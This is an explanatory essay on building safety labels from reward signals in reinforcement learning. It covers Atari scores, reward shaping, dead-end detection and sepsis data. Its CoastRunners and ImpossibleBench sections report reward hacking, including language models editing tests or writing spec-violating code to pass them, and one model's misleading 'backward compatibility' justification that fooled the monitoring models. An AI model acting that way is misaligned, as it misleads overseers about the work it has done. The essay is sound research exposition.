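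Training results from Goodall and Belardinelli are consistent with this. In Double Dunk, an agent with their shield and one without it both reached a best score of 24, but the unshielded agent committed 877,499 violations during training and the shielded agent 66,248. In Enduro, five agents had best scores between 2,365 and 2,383, while their violations ranged from 108,000 to 174,217. The comparison is only suggestive, since each best score comes from a single episode and the violations are totals over one training run.

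The four remaining properties are harder to classify. In Seaquest, a submarine game, running out of oxygen and surfacing too early probably belong with the merged events, because each destroys the submarine just as a collision does. For Kung-Fu Master, Goodall and Belardinelli list loss of energy separately from loss of a life, so the life counter presumably misses some energy loss. In Gopher, the violation occurs when a carrot is eaten. The descriptions of the Kung-Fu Master and Gopher properties don't suggest that the player loses points.

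### Would a richer score solve the problem?

One might blame these failures on the crude scoring of old video games. A designer could simply make overheating cost something that no other event costs. Atari scores are whole numbers, so a fine of half a point would be enough:

new reward = old reward − 0.5 if the cannon has just overheated

new reward = old reward otherwise

A reward ending in .5 could then have only one cause, so the new score would give no false alarms or misses as long as the labelling function received the unclipped reward for every frame.

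The objection is correct, but something has to trigger the fine. ALE does not report when the cannon overheats, so a programmer would have to write a function that detects it, for example by reading the temperature bar. That function is already the labelling function for `overheat`, so adding its output to the reward and then extracting it again saves no work.

Goodall and Belardinelli assume that an expert has already labelled the states, and their software computes the cost signal from those labels.

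Even this signal merges events. The formula for Seaquest is

(surface ⇒ diver) ∧ ¬hit ∧ ¬out-of-oxygen

which requires the submarine to surface only with a rescued diver on board, to avoid being hit, and not to run out of oxygen. A positive cost shows that the agent has broken at least one of these requirements but not which one. A researcher who later wanted to study oxygen alone would have to go back to the separate labels. The criterion applies to a cost signal just as it does to a score: it can separate only those events that someone has already chosen to separate.

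Sometimes a game's designers have already separated unsafe events from safe ones for reasons unrelated to safety. The designers of Boxing and Ice Hockey used points to show who was winning, and researchers can now use those points as safety labels with almost no extra work. It is therefore worth reading a game's manual before writing code to analyse its screen.

The objection is also stronger for new environments than for old ones. Assault's code must detect overheating, since the game destroys the cannon when it overheats. Researchers who use ALE treat that code as a black box, but the developer of a new environment could report the event with a line or two of code. The developer would still have to decide in advance which events matter for safety, but could then report them directly instead of encoding them in the score.

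## What the sign of a reward does and does not show

The single-loss rule, which marks every step with a negative reward as unsafe, works for Ice Hockey. It is tempting to use the same rule everywhere, because every environment pays rewards and a negative number looks like a verdict on what has just happened. The argument from "negative" to "unsafe" needs three premises:

- Zero is neutral, so a step with a negative reward is worse than a step in which nothing happens.
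- Only harm costs points.
- Harm always costs points.

Labeling negative rewards as unsafe produces no false alarms if zero is neutral and only harm makes the reward negative. It catches every harm if harm always makes the reward negative. Each of these assumptions holds in only some environments.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Take a task that never ends, with a discount factor γ below 1, and suppose that a programmer adds the same number k to every reward. The return becomes

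(R₁ + k) + γ(R₂ + k) + γ²(R₃ + k) + … = G + k(1 + γ + γ² + …) = G + k/(1 − γ)

Every policy gains the same extra amount, k/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies does not change.

Suppose an agent earns 0, 1 or 2 per step, depending on how well it runs a machine. Subtracting 3 turns these rewards into −3, −2 and −1. With γ = 0.9, every policy's return falls by 30, so the agent has no reason to run the machine differently. But the single-loss rule, which reported no violations before, now marks every step as unsafe. Adding a constant can instead hide real events. In an endless version of Ice Hockey, adding 1 would turn −1, 0 and 1 into 0, 1 and 2, and the rule would no longer mark the opponent's goals as unsafe.

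Programmers shift rewards for reasons unrelated to safety. One training technique subtracts the average reward so far from each new reward to speed up learning, which it does especially when γ is close to 1. A negative reward then means only that the step's original reward was below average. As the agent improves, the average rises, so an event that used to bring a positive reward may start to bring a negative one.

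### When episodes differ in length

The result depends on the task never ending. If an episode ends after T steps, adding k to each reward changes the return by k(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), or by kT if there is no discounting. A policy with longer episodes therefore gains or loses more than one with shorter episodes.

Suppose a robot receives −1 at every step until the episode ends. It can reach its destination in 20 steps or fall down a staircase after 3. Without discounting, the trip has a return of −20 and the fall a return of −3, so the agent does better by falling. If the programmer adds 2 to every reward, the returns become +20 and +3, and the trip is better. Wandering without ever arriving would then have an even higher return. The zero point is not arbitrary in this example, because adding a constant changes what the agent should do.

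With discounting, the effect of adding a constant k to every reward depends on how soon the episode ends. At γ = 0.99, an episode of 1,000 steps gains more than 99.99% of the full k/(1 − γ), while an episode of 10 steps gains less than 10% of it. The constant therefore hardly affects the choice between two long episodes, but it can reverse the choice between ending an episode now and continuing.

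These tasks have a fixed zero because the agent receives nothing after the task ends. If it kept receiving k at every later step, all policies would again gain the same amount. A negative reward means that the step is worse for the agent's return than having already finished.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, reach a similar conclusion from a person's preferences. They list conditions under which a reward function can represent someone's preferences between possible histories, and prove that this function is then unique up to a positive scale factor. Doubling every reward preserves the preferences, but adding a constant to each reward can change them, because they also compare histories of different lengths. The empty history, in which nothing has happened yet, has a value of zero, so if a single step has a negative reward, the person would rather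 it had not happened.

This is the best argument for the premise that zero is neutral, but it concerns what a person prefers, and someone may prefer to skip a step because it is dangerous or because it is slow. In the robot example, every step of the safe trip gets a reward of −1, and so does the fall.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent toward a distant goal, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of shaping that never changes which policies are best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A move from s to s′ then earns, on top of its ordinary reward,

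F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, nearly all of these additions cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The potential of every state after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting state's potential remains, assuming that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The agent cannot change where it started, so its choices affect the total reward exactly as much as before. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, notes that the identity holds for every policy, so near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

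Individual rewards can change a lot. Suppose a robot is at either its charging dock or a workbench, and at each step it can stay or move to the other place. It receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays at the workbench and 0 otherwise. Let γ be 0.9, the dock's potential be 10, and the workbench's potential be 0.

| Move | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the dock | 0 | −1 | −1 |
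| Dock to workbench | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Stay at the workbench | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Workbench to dock | 0 | +9 | +9 |

With the original rewards, a robot at the dock does best to go to the workbench and stay there. Staying at the workbench forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so going there from the dock and staying is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Staying at the dock is worth 0. With the new rewards, going to the workbench and staying is worth −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1, and staying at the dock is worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. Both values have fallen by 10, so going to the workbench is still better by 9.

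The move to the workbench is harmless and is the robot's best action at the dock, yet it now has the lowest reward in the table. The move back to the dock has the highest reward, although the best policy never makes that move.

Shaping can also make a negative reward zero or positive. Suppose the robot knocks something over while moving from the dock to the workbench, and the original reward for that move is −10. A potential of −10 at the dock would add 10, bringing the reward to 0. The robot would have just as much reason to avoid the move as before, but the single-loss rule would no longer flag it.

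No sensible designer would choose the potentials in the table, since useful ones rise toward the goal. But sensible potentials also produce negative rewards for harmless steps, as a bicycle example from Klassen shows. The rider loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction, the rider earns more by circling than by arriving. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which this happened. An agent that was rewarded for driving a bicycle toward a goal, but not punished for driving away, circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

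Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the route solve the problem. Each step forward still earns the extra 3 points, but a step back now loses an extra 3, so its reward falls from −1 to −4. The extra loss only takes back a bonus that the rider received earlier, and riding back is no more dangerous than before.

Adding a constant is a special case of shaping. In a task that never ends, giving every state the potential −k/(1 − γ) adds exactly k to each reward. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that no other added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policies. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that this converse relies on an assumption about the environment's transitions, which later work weakens. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all changes to a reward function, additive or not, that preserve the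 best policies.

An agent's best behaviour therefore doesn't determine the signs of its rewards. Someone who receives an environment with shaped rewards but no record of the potentials cannot infer harm from a negative reward or safety from a non-negative one.

### Charges on time in Skiing

One could reply that nobody applied reward shaping to the scores of Atari games. Each game's designer decided what would add or subtract points. A reward of zero then means that the score did not change, which is a reasonable definition of "nothing happened".

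This reply is correct for Boxing and Ice Hockey if the labelling function reads the rewards before any training software shifts or shapes them. But it supports only the premise that zero is neutral. The designer may still have taken points away for something harmless, most commonly the passage of time.

In Skiing, the player steers a skier down a slope. According to the Farama Foundation's *Skiing* page, the goal is to pass through all the gates in the fastest time, and each missed gate adds five seconds. A skier who hits a gate or a tree gets up and continues. The page for an earlier version, the Farama Foundation's *Skiings*, mentions that the skier loses time by falling.

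An agent that maximises its reward will ski fast only if taking longer lowers its reward. Even a run with no missed gates or falls therefore has a negative total. If ALE subtracts the time penalty throughout the run, nearly every step has a negative reward, and the single-loss rule marks nearly the whole run as unsafe.

A negative reward in Skiing means only that time has passed. The zero point still matters, because runs differ in length and adding a constant large enough to make every reward positive would teach the agent to ski slowly.

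The size of a reward may be more useful than its sign. A step of four frames lasts about a fifteenth of a second, so if the game adds the five seconds for a missed gate all at once, that penalty is about 75 times the penalty for an ordinary step. A rule with a threshold between the two could then count missed gates. The final time alone is not enough to count them, because a clean run of 40 seconds and a 30-second run with two missed gates both end with a time of 40 seconds.

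A reward threshold would not detect a collision with a tree. The clock runs at the same speed while the skier is lying in the snow, so the penalty for each step stays the same. The collision makes the run longer, but so does skiing cautiously, so a long run does not necessarily mean that the skier hit a tree.

### Small losses and free deaths in Pitfall!

*Pitfall!* is a better test than Skiing of whether harm coincides with lost points, because it deducts no points for time and its losses all come from mishaps. The player guides an explorer named Harry through a jungle in search of treasure. The player starts with 2,000 points and three lives, and each treasure is worth between 2,000 and 5,000 points. According to the magazine guide *Conquering Pitfall* (1982), the player loses at most 22 points to a rolling log and 100 for falling into a pit, but "killing one of your three Harrys does not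 cost you any points".

| Event | Change in score | Lives lost | Single-loss rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry touches a log | up to −22 | 0 | unsafe |
| Harry falls into a pit | −100 | 0 | unsafe |
| Harry dies | 0 | 1 | safe |

The rule flags both minor accidents and misses every death. A researcher who used it to compare two agents could rate one that dies three times as safer than one that trips over a single log. The life counter labels deaths correctly, and the score is still useful for mishaps Harry survives.

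Even for logs, the number of negative rewards can exceed the number of accidents. The loss depends on how long Harry touches the log, so one accident can produce negative rewards over several steps.

The scoring also gives an inexperienced agent a reason to do nothing. An agent that has not yet found a treasure has only lost points, and it can avoid many of the losses by not exploring, much as an agent in *Tennis* can avoid losing points by taking no action. For *Pitfall!*, this is a prediction based on the scoring rules, not a training result. If it is right, an agent that had learned almost nothing about the game would have a very good safety record under the single-loss rule.

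### A high score as evidence of a violation

*Pitfall!* doesn't penalize a death, but other environments give an agent more reward when it behaves badly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route rather than directly for progress along the course, and OpenAI had assumed that these points would reflect success in the race.

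The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. Its boat kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. On average, the agent scored 20 percent more than human players.

OpenAI mentions no loss of points for the fires or the crashes. If there was none, the single-loss rule would not label these runs unsafe, and a researcher who took a high score as a sign of safe driving would rate this agent safer than the humans.

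DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. With a potential-based reward and no discounting, a boat that looped back to the same state would have gained nothing from the shaping, because it would have lost on the way back any points it gained by reaching a target.

The high score can itself serve as a label. OpenAI reports that circling brought a higher score than the agent could have earned by completing the course in the normal way. If M is the highest score possible in a normal race, then

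unsafe at step t if r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ > M

where "unsafe" means that the agent has stopped racing normally. Any score above M proves this, so the rule gives no false alarms. It can miss violations, because a boat that circles for only a minute may finish below M.

M is hard to find. The average score of human players is too low to use, since a skilled player can beat it by 20 percent without leaving the course. M has to come from the rules of the game and the positions of the targets.

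### Coding tasks that nobody can pass legitimately

A researcher doesn't need to find M if they build the task so that the highest legitimate score is zero. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this for language models that write code. The model receives a specification in ordinary language and a set of tests, short programs that run the code and compare its output with an expected value. Passing the tests earns a good score, but a pass normally doesn't show whether the model solved the problem or found a way around the tests.

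Zhong and colleagues took tasks from two existing collections. LiveCodeBench contains self-contained programming puzzles, and SWE-bench contains faults from real software projects with many files. They had another language model alter the tests so that they contradicted the specification, in one of two ways:

- A one-off change replaces one expected value. If the specification implies that f(2) = 4, the altered test demands f(2) = 5.
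- A conflicting change keeps the correct test and adds a contradictory one, so that f(2) has to equal both 4 and 5.

Under the instructions, the models had to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model that obeyed would fail every task. The pass rate is therefore the cheating rate, and a pass is labeled a violation, the reverse of the usual label.

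If an alteration accidentally left a task solvable, the label would wrongly flag a legitimate pass. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran each altered test on the project's known correct solution and on the unchanged code, and discarded the task if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. After these and other exclusions, each version had 349 tasks. The LiveCodeBench versions had 103 tasks each and did not go through this check, because the puzzles have no standard solutions.

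The following results are for GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025. Later models may behave differently, but the method works the same way for any model.

| Tasks | Condition | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | strict instructions | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | strict instructions | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | looser instructions | 66% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | option to stop and ask for human help | 9% |
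| LiveCodeBench, one-off | strict instructions | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | looser instructions | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | strict instructions | 1% |

The 2.9% on the one-off puzzles is only three tasks out of 103. Nobody had checked these tasks against a correct solution, so a few faulty alterations could account for all three, but they can't explain the rates above 50% on SWE-bench.

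The large differences between conditions show that a cheating rate describes a model in a particular setting. The option to stop also lowered the cheating rate of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate across all the models on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%, and raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%.

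Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that satisfied the tests but not the specification. The label depends only on the result, so it covers both methods even if nobody anticipated them. It misses failed attempts, so the cheating rate is a lower bound on the share of tasks in which a model tried to cheat.

A pass also doesn't show what the model intended. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop a program from using outdated option names, but the altered test still required one of them. The model kept the outdated name in use and justified this as "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. The label means only that the code broke the specification, which is true in either case.

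These labels are reliable enough to test other methods of detecting cheating. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models read the records of successful attempts and judge whether each involved cheating. The models caught 86–89% of the cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. The "backward compatibility" argument was among those that misled them.

The label's main limitation is that it works only on tasks designed for it. On an ordinary task, a legitimate solution and a successful cheat both get a passing score, so no rule based on the score can tell them apart.

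### Visible and held-out tests

Ordinary tasks require a second score. A researcher can divide the tests for each task into a visible set, which the model may read and which determines its reward, and a held-out set, which it never sees. The natural rule is:

suspicious if the code passes the visible tests and fails the held-out ones

Passing the visible tests but failing the held-out tests is weaker evidence of cheating than passing an impossible task. Suppose a model passes the visible tests on 90 tasks out of 100, and 70 of those solutions also pass the held-out tests. The other 20 are suspicious, but some may be honest attempts with a bug that the visible tests miss. Some of the 70 may involve cheating. For example, a model might edit a visible test that it could not get to run and still write code that works. The number of cheats could therefore be higher or lower than 20.

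Splitting the tests at random into two sets of the same size makes the gap easier to interpret, because code written without access to either set should pass both equally often on average. A higher pass rate on the visible tests must then come from the model's access to them. It does not have to come from cheating, because a model that honestly corrects its code after each failed test also fits the visible tests better than the held-out ones.

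Researchers can also hide all the tests so that models have nothing to exploit. When Zhong and colleagues did this, the cheating rate on the impossible SWE-bench tasks fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored their performance there. It prevented the models from editing the tests, which was Claude Opus 4.1's main way of cheating, but they could still write code to fit the tests they had read.

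Held-out tests provide useful labels only while they stay out of the reward. If a developer trains a model on the held-out results, the model can learn to fit those tests too, even without reading them. The gap between its scores on the original and held-out tests would then shrink whether or not the model had stopped cheating, and the developer would need a new set of tests to find out if it had.

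## Labelling the states that lead to a recorded failure

A score-based label marks the step at which a failure changes the score, which may come long after the mistake that caused it. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. If it is closer than that at full speed, no driver can prevent the crash, but a label based on the crash stays "safe" until the car hits the wall.

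A state is a dead end if failure is certain whatever the agent does next. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) uses a closely related idea from control theory, the viability kernel, which it defines as the set of states from which some policy avoids failure with probability 1. It calls states outside the kernel unviable. In a deterministic environment, the unviable states are exactly the dead ends and the failure states. A stochastic environment can also have unviable states that are not dead ends, such as one from which the best policy still fails 5% of the time.

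If all the possible transitions are known, a program can find the unsafe states exactly. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) describes a method that starts each failed state at 1 and every other state at 0, then repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, until the values stop changing. Nobody can list all the transitions for an Atari game or a hospital patient, so a program has to learn from runs instead.

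### Values that are probabilities of failure

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, showed how to do this with ordinary reinforcement learning. They keep the environment's states, actions and transition probabilities but replace its rewards:

reward = −1 on entering a failed terminal state

reward = 0 at every other step

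A terminal state is one in which a run ends. Returns are not discounted (γ = 1), so a run that ends in failure has a return of −1 however long it takes. Any other run has a return of 0. A policy's average return is therefore the negative of its probability of failure.

The program looks for the highest average return. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return of taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards, and V(s) for the value of the best action in s. The two are linked by the Bellman equation:

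Q(s, a) = the sum over next states s′ of P(s, a, s′) × [reward + V(s′)]

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a

Choosing well here means failing as rarely as possible, so −Q(s, a) is the minimum probability of failure after action a. Fatemi and colleagues split this risk into three parts:

−Q(s, a) = P_D + F_D + M_D

P_D is the probability that the action leads to a dead end, and F_D is the probability that it leads to immediate failure. M_D is the probability that it leads to neither but the run still fails later, even with the best possible choices from then on.

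Suppose an action leads to a dead end with probability 0.3, to immediate failure with probability 0.1, and otherwise to a state from which best play still fails 5% of the time. The action's risk is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.43.

It matters that only the failure carries a reward or penalty. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) shows that when ordinary actions carry penalties and a dead end carries a fixed one, a state near a dead end can have a higher expected penalty than the dead end itself. If the dead-end penalty is 100, and a state's only action has a penalty of 5 and leads to a dead end 99% of the time, the state's expected penalty is 5 + 0.99 × 100 = 104. The state looks worse than the dead end even though it offers a 1% chance of escape.

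### The theorem and the cap on actions

Fatemi and colleagues prove the following for environments with separate, countable states and actions and fixed transition probabilities:

- A state is a dead end if and only if every action in it has the value −1.
- An action is certain to lead to a dead end or to immediate failure if and only if its value is −1.
- Some threshold between −1 and 0 separates these actions from all others, and it is the same in every state.
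- If a policy never chooses an action with a probability above 1 + Q(s, a), then it chooses any action for which P_D + F_D is at least λ with a probability of at most 1 − λ.

The first result follows from the returns. Every run from a dead end has a return of −1, so the average return is also −1. Conversely, returns lie between −1 and 0, so they can average −1 only if every run fails. If every run fails even under the best policy, every run fails under any policy.

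The third result guarantees that a threshold exists, but the threshold may have to lie extremely close to −1, because an action that fails 99.99% of the time is not certain to fail.

The last result caps how often a policy may take a risky action. In the example above, P_D + F_D is 0.4, so the policy should choose the action at most 60% of the time. The cap is slightly stricter, at 1 − 0.43 = 0.57, because it also counts failures that may come later.

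The cap gives weak protection. If the only alternative is a harmless action, a policy at the cap still has a 0.57 × 0.43, or about 25%, chance of failing because of this one decision. The cap can also be impossible to satisfy. If there are only two actions and each carries a risk of 0.6, both are capped at 0.4, but their probabilities must add up to 1. In a dead end, every cap is zero, so no policy can satisfy them.

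*Successor Features for Efficient Multisubject Controlled Text Generation* (2023) describes how Cao and colleagues applied the same cap to language models. An action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of one), and a failure is a finished text with undesired content. Almost no opening makes a failure certain, so they relaxed the definition of a dead end to include any state from which the probability of failure is at least a chosen threshold β.

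### Tracing one recorded failure

The values can also separate bad choices from bad luck in a single run. Suppose the agent is in a state whose best action has a risk of 0.10, but it chooses an action with a risk of 0.43 and lands in a dead end, where the risk is 1. The choice raised the risk by 0.33, and chance raised it by another 0.57. The risk then stays at 1 until the failure shows in the score.

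In general, the choice at each step adds V(s) − Q(s, a) to the risk. This amount is never negative, because V(s) is the value of the best action. Chance can also raise or lower the risk, but its average effect is zero. Over a failed run, the starting risk and all the changes add up to 1.

In an environment without chance, the risk is always 0 or 1. If a failed run began in a safe state, exactly one choice raised the risk from 0 to 1. For the car, it was the choice not to brake at the last moment when braking would have prevented the crash. A researcher can label that choice instead of the crash.

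### Why every run has to end

Fatemi and colleagues require that at least one possible run from each state reaches a terminal state. The construction needs a further condition, because this one does not guarantee that the Bellman equation has a unique solution. Suppose a game stays frozen until the player presses a button, as Bowling does, and pressing it always leads to failure. Waiting forever avoids the failure, so the correct value of the frozen state is 0. But the Bellman equation for that state reduces to V = max(V, −1), which is true for every V between −1 and 0. A program that started with all values at −1 would never correct this one and would label the frozen state a dead end.

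Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, rule this out by assuming that every run eventually ends. They also trained a network on the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with failures as the only endings that had a fixed value. The network labelled every state they tested as unsafe, although the robot's actual risk of falling was at most 1% in 23.6% of those states.

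Their remedy is to define success as well. Failed states get the value 0, goal states get 1, and every other state gets the probability of reaching a goal before a failure. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) uses the same quantity to compare a robot's possible plans.

Fatemi and colleagues compute a second set of values, with a reward of +1 for a good ending. If every run ends either well or badly, the highest chance of success is 1 minus the lowest risk of failure, so the second set is redundant in theory. In practice, it is useful as a check because the networks that estimate the values make errors.

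### What discounting breaks

Discounting would also determine the values of runs that never end. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (2026) gives a technical reason for such a change. It uses a related equation for how far an agent can stay from failure, and repeated updates of that equation may not converge without a modification.

Discounted values understate the probability of distant failures. At γ = 0.99, a certain failure 100 steps away has a value of −0.99⁹⁹, or about −0.37, so it looks like a 37% risk. An action with a 40% chance of immediate failure and no later risk would look worse, even though it gives the agent a 60% chance of survival.

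*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that discounted values can still identify dead ends if the environment is deterministic and every dead end leads to failure within H steps. Under best play, a safe state then has a discounted risk of exactly 0 and a dead end has one of at least γ^(H−1), so any threshold between the two separates them. This method fails when outcomes depend on chance, since it would label the 40% gamble above a dead end.

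Leaving out the discount has a drawback in tasks without a natural end. If a walking robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling at every step, whatever it does, it will eventually fall, so its risk is 1 from every state and every state is a dead end. This result is correct but useless. Adding a goal or a time limit makes the risk meaningful again.

### Life-Gate

Fatemi and colleagues first tested their method on Life-Gate, a small grid where the agent can move in four directions or stay put. A run ends at a "life gate" or a "death gate". In part of the grid, a drift pushes the agent to the right 40% of the time. In the dead-end area, the agent's actions have no effect. At each step it moves right with 70% probability and otherwise stays put, until it reaches a death gate. The agent receives only its coordinates, so it gets no signal when it enters this area.

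The program used Q-learning, which moves the value of an action toward the reward received plus the value of the best action in the next square. All values started at 0, so the first death lowered only the value of the last action before the gate. The other four actions in that square were still at 0, so the square still looked safe. Its value started to fall only after the program had tried all five actions, and the value of the square before it could then fall too. The label spread back over repeated runs from the gate to the edge of the dead-end area.

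Fatemi and colleagues stopped training before the values had fully converged. A threshold of −0.7 still separated most dead ends from the other squares, though it missed some in the top row of the area. A looser threshold of −0.2 could serve as a warning while escape was still possible.

Dead ends are also easier to learn than good play. Only dead ends and failures can follow a dead end, so its value doesn't depend on how well the program has learned the rest of the environment.

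### Sepsis patients

The main study concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Fatemi and colleagues used the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients, 1,881 of whom died, from MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston hospital. The records contain 44 variables, such as age and heart rate, in four-hour steps. Each treatment combines one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, so there are 25 possible treatments.

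One network compressed each patient's history into a state, and two others estimated the values for death and for recovery. The researchers trained the networks on 75% of the patients and reported results for another 20%. A red flag required a value of −0.25 or lower for death and 0.75 or lower for recovery, which meant that both networks estimated the risk of death at 25% or more. A yellow flag required both estimates to be at least 15%.

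A flag can apply to the treatment a patient received or to the patient's state. For a state, the researchers used the median value of the 25 treatments instead of the highest, because the highest may be the one the network overestimates most. The following table shows the share with a red flag at different times before the end of the record.

| Time before the end | Treatments, patients who died | Treatments, survivors | States, patients who died | States, survivors |
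|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 hours | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 4 hours | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

The flags clearly help predict who will die, but they miss most deaths. A day before the end, about 88% of the treatments given to patients who later died had no red flag. The test group had 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. If the 24-hour rates applied to all of them, about 16 survivors and 34 patients who died would have a flagged treatment, so roughly one flag in three would be for a patient who recovered.

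Such a flag is not necessarily a mistake, because a risk of 25% leaves a good chance of survival. However, a red flag does not mark a dead end in the theorem's sense, which requires a value of −1, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading it as one. How long a patient stays flagged is better evidence of a dead end, because a patient cannot leave one. Of the patients who died, 32.6% stayed under a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

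To study the period around the first flag, the researchers aligned the records of 77 survivors and 74 patients who died. The estimated values began to fall sharply 4 to 8 hours before the first red or yellow flag, or one to two steps in the data. At the same time, doctors greatly increased the doses of fluid and vasopressors. The networks rated other treatments as safer than the ones the patients received.

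Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment may have contributed to the decline. The records are equally consistent with doctors raising the doses because the patients were getting worse. The two groups had similar severity scores before the turning point, which makes it less likely that one was much sicker from the start, but the doctors may have reacted to signs that the 44 variables don't include.

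The records cannot confirm a dead end either. A recovery shows that none of the patient's earlier states was a dead end, but a death doesn't show that any of them was, because an untried treatment might have worked. The recorded endings also include cases in which staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. A state that often leads to such a decision can look like a medical dead end even if further treatment might have helped.

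### A more cautious estimate

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) replaces the average return with the average over the worst outcomes, for example the worst 10%. The paper tests this on 6,188 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer database, 836 of whom died. Warnings came about 10 hours earlier on average than with the original method. The estimates also separated patients who died from survivors better, raising the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, from 0.66 to 0.79.

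The focus on the worst outcomes cannot by itself explain the better separation, because it never improves the order in which actions are ranked by risk. Each run's true return is either −1 or 0. If an action fails with probability p, the worst 10% of its outcomes have an average return of −p/0.1 for p below 0.1, and −1 for any higher p. A 1% risk becomes −0.1, a 5% risk becomes −0.5, and a 10% risk gets the same value as a dead end. This spreads small risks further apart and gives all risks of 10% or more the same value.

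The improvement must therefore come from better estimates, and a comparison by Killian and colleagues supports this. They kept the original average and only added a training penalty against overestimating treatments that are rare in the data, and that alone raised the area to 0.77. Survivors also received their warnings earlier by a similar margin, so some of the ten hours of earlier warning reflects greater caution.

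### Labelling a fixed number of steps

A simpler way to extend a failure label to earlier states is to mark the last few states before each failure. In *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016) labelled the last k states before a catastrophe as dangerous and earlier ones as safe. They trained a network to distinguish the two, multiplied its output by a "fear factor", and subtracted the result from the values the agent was learning. In three Atari games, they counted every lost life as a catastrophe.

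It is difficult to choose k, the length of the window before a failure. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the first experiments used a short window. In the unsuccessful runs, the network gave a danger above 0.5 for exactly the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. The later experiments used a window of 20. An ordinary agent typically dropped the pole or ran off the track 4,000 to 5,000 times, while some agents with the fear model did so only a few hundred times. In Seaquest, the agent with the fear model scored much higher but lost lives about as often.

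No single window fits every failure. If the car from the opening example makes ten decisions per second, it becomes unable to stop about 12 steps before the crash. At half the speed, its braking distance is a quarter as long, and the dead end begins about 6 steps before the crash. A window of 12 would also mark states in which braking would have prevented the crash.

### Risk under the current policy

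A safety critic is a network that estimates how likely a particular policy is to fail. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trains one with an equation much like the one above, but adds a discount and assumes that the agent's next action comes from its own policy. In the earlier example, suppose the agent currently fails half the time from the state in which best play fails 5% of the time. Without the discount, the risk of the action is then 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70 instead of 0.43.

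The following table compares the labels for a driver who never brakes and whose car is moving at full speed.

| Label | 100 m from the wall | 20 m from the wall | At the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash only | safe | safe | unsafe |
| Last five steps (10 m) | safe | safe | unsafe |
| Risk under best play | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk under the current policy | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) makes the same distinction for agents that have to reach a goal. A state can be a dead end for one policy or for every policy.

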